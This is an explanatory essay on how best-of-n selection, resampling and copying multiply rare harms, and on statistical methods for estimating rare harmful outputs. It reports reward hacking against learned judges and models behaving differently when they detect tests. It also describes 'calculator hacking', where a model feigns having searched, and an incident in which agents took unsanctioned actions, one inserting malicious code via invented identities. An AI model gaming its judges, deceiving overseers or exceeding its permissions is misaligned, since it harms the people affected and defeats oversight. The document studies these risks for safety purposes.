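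The same thing can happen without a head office if branches hear which plans are doing well and copy them. Let m be the average number of branches that end up using a harmful plan for each branch that originally drew one. The expected number of harmed branches is then at most N·h·m. If an average of 20 other branches copy each harmful plan, m is 21, and harmful plans are up to 210 times as common among the plans in use as among those that careful planners write. That is slightly worse than picking the best of twenty draws, even though each branch would have only one draw on record.

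How far a harmful plan spreads depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. If the harm shows up within days, the branch that drew the plan abandons it, nobody copies it, and m can fall below one. A plan that skips safety checks shows savings in the first month but may not cause an accident for years, so it spreads while it looks better than the others.

An operator can apply the same selection to the copies themselves, which may have built up different notes or instructions. If the operator shuts down the copies with the worst results and duplicates those with the best, the survivors' habits become more common in the next round. This effect compounds with each round, as it does when a model learns repeatedly from its own best outputs.

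### When one copy is enough to act

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate what happens when any one of many people can take a step that affects everyone.

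In their model, N agents consider the same initiative, whose true value V is the same whoever carries it out. Each agent estimates the value as V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is positive. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. If the initiative is harmful, so that V is below zero, an agent acts only when the error exceeds −V. The probability p that one given agent acts, and the probability P that at least one does, are

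p = 1 − F(−V)

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

This is the formula for a fleet of independent copies, with p in place of h. The model also explains p as the result of honest error. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and V is −1, one agent acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. No agent in the model is selfish or has a biased estimate. Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

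Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and compare several ways of doing so. The table shows the results for five agents with the errors above, for initiatives worth −1 and +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a positive estimate acts | 58% | 99.99% |
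| Anyone with an estimate above 1 acts | 11% | 97% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Agents pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

The second rule needs no communication. An agent about to act alone should assume that the others have probably judged the initiative less favourably, and should estimate its value on that assumption. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly lower their bids because the winner is usually the person who overestimated the most. If the true value follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for acting is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, and it continues to rise as the number of agents grows. The agents therefore need to know roughly how many of them there are. A copy of an AI system often cannot know this, so the operator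 has to set the threshold based on the number of copies.

This remedy does not transfer to a random satisficer. In the model, an agent who is not convinced does nothing, so a higher threshold means fewer harmful acts. But a random satisficer always picks one of the plans that pass, so a higher threshold raises its limit on harm. The remedy would transfer only if the assistant first drew a plan without regard to the threshold, and the office carried it out only if it passed. No plan would then be more likely to be carried out than it was to be drawn.

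Voting and pooling work because independent errors tend to cancel. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, and copies of one model may not meet this condition. If five copies share the same error, they all act or all hold back, and the harmful initiative goes ahead 16% of the time under every rule in the table that acts on a positive estimate. Five identical copies are no more likely to act than one, so the curse disappears, but voting no longer reduces the risk either.

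*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, disputes the common impression that the unilateralist's curse applies to agents as such. A commenter on the post observes that an agent that knows it is fallible will act conservatively and only with some probability. For example, if five agents have the same evidence and want a 50% chance that at least one acts, each should act with a probability of 13%. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without communicating, but they doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. Copies that each follow a fixed rule are fully subject to the curse unless the rule takes the number of copies into account.

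They also consider the objection that history has often favoured people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They answer that successful cases may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. Copies of an AI system don't have this reluctance to act alone unless the designer builds it in.

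Safeguards that give every copy a veto have the opposite problem to the curse. If all five agents must approve, the harmful initiative goes ahead only about one time in 10,000, but at least one agent blocks the beneficial one 58% of the time. If a company responds to those refusals by resubmitting the same plan until all five approve, it is resampling, and with enough attempts it will get the harmful plan through too.

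## Measuring what selection does to model outputs

The limits so far describe the worst that repeated selection can do. Its average effect depends on the judge. Researchers measure this effect by running best-of-n with increasing n and grading the chosen outputs by a better standard than the judge's. Average quality usually rises over the first few draws, but studies differ in whether and how soon it later falls.

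### A large model in the role of the truth

Grading thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human graders. It had 6 billion parameters and was trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Each smaller model then scored n answers from a language model, and the highest-scoring answer was kept. As n grew, the smaller model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

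One formula fits the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the model, which follows from n by the formula given earlier. The gain in gold score over an ordinary answer is

R = d(α − βd),

where α reflects how much the judge's ranking helps at first and β how quickly its errors use up that help. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at n up to 60,000.

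The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline takes many draws. If the peak is at 2 nats, or about 19 draws, half the gain remains at about 920 draws and none at about 8,100. Beyond that, selection gives worse answers than taking the first draw.

The judge's size and training largely determine where a curve lies. Both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count, and larger judges reached higher peaks. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, more data brought higher gold scores and less decline. The size of the answering model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence,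 and so at about the same n. A company that upgrades its model but keeps its old judge may therefore not be able to draw more samples safely.

If a judge's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, harder selection would always raise true quality, though by less than it raised the score. The decline in true quality therefore means that either the noise has some other form or the judge makes systematic errors on the answers it ranks highest.

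### Judges that fail and judges that hold up

A gold score still comes from a model, but a program can check the answers to some tasks, and on those tasks the decline can be much steeper. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested a 3-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning problems (BBH-Hard), with a learned reward model as the judge. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at 512 draws.

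| Judge | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with a penalty for atypical answers | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When its prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can rate reliably, so the system lowers the answer's score. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, but it helped on the other two sets. On those two sets, picking the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. The penalty does not change the density-ratio cap of n, and it would not catch a harmful answer that looks ordinary.

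*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared two judges on the task of choosing among computer programs. When the judge ran each program, the true reward of the chosen one rose steadily to 0.831 at 2,048 draws. When the judge was a learned model, its own score rose throughout, but true reward peaked near 512 draws and then fell to 0.104. Fresh checks recovered part of the lost reward. In a further experiment, each of ten rounds drew 512 programs, ran the 32 that the learned judge scored highest, and retrained the judge on the results. The true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306, whereas it fell to 0.125 when the judge was not retrained.

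More draws can also help when the judge is much weaker. In simulations, *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) found a significant gain from choosing among candidates once the judge ranked more than about 60% of pairs correctly. But the simulation gave every pair the same chance of a wrong ranking. The flawed score in the earlier example of three answers ranks about 92% of differing pairs correctly, yet twenty draws still give slightly worse results than one, because every mistake ranks the worst answer above a better one. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many draws to use, and an operator needs to know how accurate the judge is on the outputs it ranks highest.

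Training a model against a judge is a stronger form of selection, and the judge's quality matters there too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with other models as judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, true reward peaked early and then declined while the judge's score kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, true reward reached 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached by running the tests instead, though each result comes from a single run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against an exact check raised true reward from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training against a weakened version of the check gave a reported reward of 0.940 but lowered true reward to 0.667.

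A judge can also waste effort without doing harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on GSM8K, rewarding only correct formatting. The model learned to format 97% of its answers correctly, but its accuracy rose only about a third as much as it did with an exact grader.

### How many draws a judge can bear

If a judge's training data limits how far selection can go, an operator would want to know how much more selection additional data allows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models. The researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the n at which true quality peaked.

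They also proved a ceiling in a simplified model, where the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that selection may use, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The average gain in true quality is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Harder selection can raise the ceiling while K is the smaller term. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the judge has no more information to select on, and only more data can raise the ceiling. The data term grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%.

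The formula also suggests that the useful n can grow at most in proportion to M, because best-of-n has a divergence of roughly log n. With the selection method that Aouad and colleagues construct to approach the ceiling, the useful n grows only with the square root of M. An operator who wants to double the number of draws should therefore expect to need two to four times as many comparisons.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), even when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest judge, though, log M fitted nearly as well, and the researchers could not distinguish the two with their test. The data favoured the square root only for the larger judges.

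Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true quality can change as n grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the first extra draw. When quality rises and then falls, they call the n at which it peaks the hacking threshold. In the earlier example with three answers, the threshold is four draws. To find the threshold, they take a sample of outputs with both the judge's score and the true score, then solve an equation for the n at which one more draw stops helping.

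The curve has at most one turning point when true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Their theorem claims this for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose an output is good if its score falls between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then gives a good output 45% of the time with one draw, 76% with four, 10% with a hundred and 99% with five thousand, so the curve turns twice. An operator who has found one peak should therefore not assume that the curve has no more turns beyond the range tested.

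Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth and selected answers with 44-million-parameter judges trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and the method found the peak. In others, the judge disagreed with the truth from the start, and not selecting at all was best. In a separate artificial test, the judge ranked answers correctly except in the top 5%, where it reversed the order. With about 50 or more draws, picking an answer at random, with higher odds for higher scores, gave about 10% more true reward than keeping the highest-scoring one.

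Losses can be much larger in the worst case than these averages. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can fall short of the policy it should match by at least about 0.17·ε·√N, where ε is the judge's typical error on ordinary outputs (the root of its mean squared error). A bad answer with a probability of about 3/N will appear among N draws about 95% of the time. The judge can be very wrong about an answer that rare without raising its average error much, and the possible mistake grows with √N. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in this example is at least about 0.05 at 32 draws and 0.19 at 512. Halving the judge's typical error therefore offsets only a fourfold increase in draws.

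### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n on people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds. The researchers measured how many percentage points people's agreement with a statement moved, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

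In one method, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At every turn, the system drew 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasiveness of two open Llama 3.1 models by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

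The gain was smaller for the leading commercial models, at 0.63 points over two experiments, one of which showed no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. When a model's replies vary little, best-of-n has little effect, whether the judge is good or bad.

The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect. The judge favoured replies with more checkable claims, and the number of these claims rose by 1.15 per conversation. Across the whole study, the conversations with the most such claims were the most persuasive and tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models instead to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and left persuasion almost unchanged.

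Because the judge chose at every turn, the caps multiply across turns. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so with 12 candidates a turn, a given set of replies could become up to 12^7, or about 36 million, times as likely as without selection. The measured shift in accuracy was far smaller than this limit allows, because predicted persuasion was only loosely related to false claims. The design does not show how the effect depends on n, because each experiment used one number of candidates and the experiments also differed in their models.

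### Testing a quantilizer

Few researchers have tested a quantilizer in practice. Carey changed the scoring in three standard simulated tasks so that an agent could score well while failing at the real aim.

| Task | Score given to the agent | True aim | What an agent that maximized the score did | Recorded human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
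| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Each quantilizer imitated the players in the top fraction q of recorded games, so selection applied to complete series of actions. This is the safer way to quantilize when harms can combine. His method description gives q between 0.125 and 0.5, but the published results use q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

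A smaller q gave a higher score in Hopper and Mountain Car, as intended, but Video Pinball showed no clear trend. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation on the true aim. Larger values of q hardly improved on imitation there.

The advantage in Hopper probably came from the human games. In those games, more forward lean tended to go with better play, so picking the top 1% selected good players. The same score was a poor guide for the maximizer because the maximizer leaned much further than any player had.

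The Hopper agent also did not draw its actions at random, which the theorem requires. Players could push each of the three joints one way, push it the other way, or leave it alone, but the trained agent applied the average of the pushes it predicted. If a player pushed one way half the time and the other way half the time, the agent would not push at all. An averaged push can be one that no player ever made, and the base distribution then sets no limit on its harm. The paper's best result is therefore evidence for imitating high-scoring games, and only indirect evidence for random selection.

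### When the judge makes enormous errors

The studies above used judges whose errors seem to stay moderate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens if a few errors are enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. In a bell curve, by contrast, extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter.

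Suppose a fraction 1/x³ of outputs from the base distribution score above x, for every x ≥ 1, and the judge gives very high scores only by mistake. A procedure matches the base distribution except that it produces outputs scoring above a threshold t with probability 1/t. The table shows the result as t grows.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Density ratio above it | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
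|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in a million | 10^12 | 0.00003 | 1.5 |

As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero but the gain in score persists. A probability of 100/t instead of 1/t would make the gain a hundred times larger, and the divergence would still vanish. True quality does not improve, because almost every output is ordinary and the rest score highly only through the judge's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for every heavy-tailed score. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They also prove that it cannot happen with light-tailed scores, for which a small divergence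 allows only a small gain.

A quantilizer cannot behave like this because its density ratio never exceeds 1/q, while the ratios in the table grow without limit. A cap on KL divergence does not rule out this behavior.

Kwa and colleagues also studied selection by threshold, the method the random satisficer uses. If the judge's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to that of ordinary ones. Almost every output that passes a very high threshold does so because of one huge error, which carries no information about quality. Meanwhile, the upper limit on the harm the satisficer can do keeps rising. If the error is still independent but has light enough tails, and true quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases average quality indefinitely.

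They examined two open reward models to see which case applies. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and used an automated search to find strings with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. Exploiting the highest-scoring string from the search would have required about 13 nats of divergence for a gain of only 0.026 in score. Catastrophic Goodhart has been proven possible, but they did not observe it in these reward models. Other reward models may be different, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

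If real judges have light tails, the theory predicts no decline, yet Gao and colleagues found one, probably because the judge's errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that is right on average at every quality level. Quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The judge scores outputs exactly if their quality is more than one unit from the mean, and otherwise makes random errors with standard deviation 2. Nearly all very high scores therefore go to middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of outputs above a very high threshold is zero, the same as for ordinary outputs. It actually approaches 1, because the best middling outputs need the smallest errors to score that high, but raising the threshold still eventually stops helping.

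### Average quality and rare harm

These experiments measure average quality when outputs are selected using a flawed score, not how often selection produces a disaster. Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts, and Aouad and colleagues used 128. If one selected output in 10,000 were disastrous, a test on 800 prompts would have a 92% chance of containing no disastrous outputs, and a single one would barely change the average. When a reward model serves as the ground truth, harms it doesn't detect do not lower measured quality at all.

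Average quality and rare harm can therefore rise together. The judge that ran the programs kept making better choices as the number of draws rose to 2,048, but with that many draws, best-of-n can make any single program up to 2,048 times as likely to be chosen as it would be with one draw. If one program in a million passes the tests and hides a serious flaw, up to one in about 490 chosen programs could contain such a flaw.

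Stopping at the n where average quality peaks can still make rare harms much more common. In the example where quality peaks at 19 draws, a harm that occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary answers could appear in nearly one of every 50 selected answers if the judge scores it highly.

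## Estimating rare harms from a limited number of tests

Every limit so far is a multiple of the harm rate of either the base distribution or a single draw. The examples assumed that this rate was one in a million or one in 100,000, but an operator has to estimate it from tests, and a good system will usually pass all of them.

### What a clean series of tests supports

Let p be the true probability that a single draw is harmful. The chance that N independent tests turn up no harm is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/N, and lower when p is larger. So if N independent tests turn up no harm, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, which is known as the *rule of three*.

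Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no harmful outputs. If one harmful output turns up in N tests, the upper limit on the rate rises from about 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests.

The planning assistant's limit of one in 100,000 assumes a base rate of one in a million. Checking that rate on plans by careful people would take 3 million harmless plans, or 12,000 years of work for a planner who writes 250 a year. Testing the limit directly would take only 300,000 harmless drafts from the assistant itself, because those drafts already include the effect of drawing from the top 10%.

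The number of tests also has to grow with the number of draws in use. After N clean tests, the expected number of harmful outputs in M draws is at most about 3M/N. To keep this limit at one or less, an operator needs about three clean tests for every draw in use. For the agents that made more than a billion decisions in a month, that would be over 3 billion tests.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and the grader recognizes every harmful output. If the grader misses half of all harmful outputs, the limit doubles to 6/N. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 draws for each of 100 prompts, and some prompts always produce harm while the rest never do, the effective number of tests is 100 and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%.

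An operator who finds a harmful output, adjusts the system and repeats the tests may be resampling until the tests pass. Even if the adjustments achieve nothing and the true rate of harmful outputs stays at 3/N, 14 series of N tests have a 51% chance of including at least one with no harmful outputs.

### Testing first draws and deploying selected ones

Testers often grade one answer per prompt, while users keep the best of several. If 3,000 first draws contain no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 0.1% per draw. If a judge then picks one of 20 draws, the output it keeps could be harmful up to 2% of the time (20 × 0.1%). If a user regenerates until satisfied and accepts one draw in 50 on average, the limit is 5% (50 × 0.1%).

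The remedy is to test the outputs that the system will deliver. The tester runs the whole procedure 3,000 times, with the same judge and the same 20 draws, and grades only the output that the judge keeps each time. If all 3,000 are harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harm in selected outputs is 0.1%. Reaching the same limit by testing first draws would take 60,000 harmless outputs. Both approaches generate 60,000 outputs, but testing selected outputs requires only a twentieth as much grading. It also measures whether the judge tends to pick harmful outputs, while the calculation of the 2% limit relies on assuming that it does.

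Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harm can be missed by testing a single answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained language models. For each request, they graded one answer built from the model's most likely choice at every step, then 10,000 randomly drawn answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
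|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few draws per request, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 draws per request it gave them to more. So a test with few draws can rank two models in the wrong order for users who draw many times.

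Some of the increase may come from errors by the grader, which was also a language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 draws each, even if the tested model never gave one. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the grader's error rate was well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

### How many draws a prompt survives

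An operator who lets people regenerate may care less about the rate per draw than about when the first harmful answer will come. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call the number of draws up to and including the first unsafe one the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*, or T. If the draws are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, then

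Pr(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L−1).

When p is one in 1,000, the first unsafe answer takes 1,000 draws on average. But the largest L that T reaches with 90% probability is only 106, so an operator who wants nine users in ten to see no unsafe answer can allow each user at most 105 draws. T is still defined when draws depend on one another, as when an attacker rewords a request after each refusal, but no single p then describes the risk.

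Most prompts produce nothing unsafe before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. They first train a model to predict T, the number of draws until the first unsafe answer, from the text of the prompt. On prompts the model has not seen, they then estimate how often an unsafe answer arrives before the predicted bound, and they choose the highest setting at which this happens for at most 10% of prompts. To save draws, they test only a random selection of these calibration prompts and give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

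The main experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier labelled each one toxic or not. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, while a simpler calibration method gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

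A bound above 20 is useful for best-of-20 because if T exceeds 20, all twenty draws are safe and no judge can pick an unsafe one. But the 90% guarantee holds across all prompts together, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may fail for a selected group. An operator who allows many draws only on the prompts with the highest bounds has selected such a group, and may have picked prompts whose bounds are mistakenly high.

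The guarantee is also far weaker than one in a million. If users of 1,000 prompts each stop just short of the bound, about 100 of the prompts may still produce an unsafe answer. The experiment limited the calibrated bounds to fewer than 2,400 draws. If draws are independent, a 10% chance of an unsafe answer within 2,400 draws corresponds to a rate of about one in 23,000 per draw.

### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

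Counting uses only whether each test failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if that prompt never did so in the test. Most of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

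Let Q(n) be the harm probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−b),

where C and b are constants that depend on the model, the prompts and the behaviour. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. In the table's invented example, a test of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows, and the formula supplies the others.

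| Prompts | Harm probability of the worst prompt, roughly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

Someone who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no harm.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They computed the probability that Claude models would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

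Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

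These errors matter more for certifying that a risk is below a set limit than for deciding whether it deserves attention. If a forecast of one in a million could be 50 times too low, it supports a limit of one in 20,000 at best. The fit also depends on ten data points, and the largest deployment in the experiments had 500,000 requests, far fewer than a popular system receives in a day.

### Reaching rarer harms with fewer draws

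Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes too many draws. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then draw from the altered version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

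For example, suppose one in 10,000 answers from the original model is harmful, and the altered model makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so that one in ten of its answers is harmful. Among 500 draws from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, the tester would probably see no harmful answers.

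The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss harms that the altered version of the model rarely produces. Angell and colleagues also asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million, but the estimate for its most harmful rewording was 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a user who tries several will not get a harmful response.

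Outside testers often have no access to the weights, but they can still use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose a tester grades 100 answers for severity, keeps the worst ten, creates 100 new prompts similar to the ones behind them, and then repeats the process with the new prompts. If 20 of the third 100 answers pass the severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. With more rounds, several hundred answers can be enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

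Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, where severity increases gradually. If a harm gives no sign until it is complete, the method has no intermediate levels of severity to follow. The prompts came from an artificial distribution over word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

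When testers cannot sample every prompt many times, they have to decide which prompts to sample further. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to rank prompts that have passed a few tests, using those results and similarities between prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimators, with an adjustable extra penalty for estimates that are too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error when someone uses the estimate to set a limit.

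### Forecasts that developers check after release

A rate of harm measured on harmful requests applies only to people who make such requests. To estimate rates for ordinary use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They then used automatic graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

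The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, a 21-fold difference. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

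The study had a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour, which matches the rule of three for 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. The simulation draws one new answer per conversation, so its rates apply to first draws, and the upper limit on the risk is higher for a user who regenerates answers.

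Real conversations have another advantage, because models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Thousands of clean results from tests that a model can recognize may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

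### From 10 runs in 122 to a rate

When tests do find harm, the operator has to work out what the observed rate means for many runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described such a case in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI gave AI agents a difficult hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

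Ten incidents in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, and if the runs were independent, a 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. At 8.2%, ten more runs under the same conditions would have a 57% chance of at least one incident, and 1,000 runs would produce about 82. But 8.2% is an average, and the rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | Chance of at least one in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
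| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 3% | 25% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | up to 7% | up to about half |

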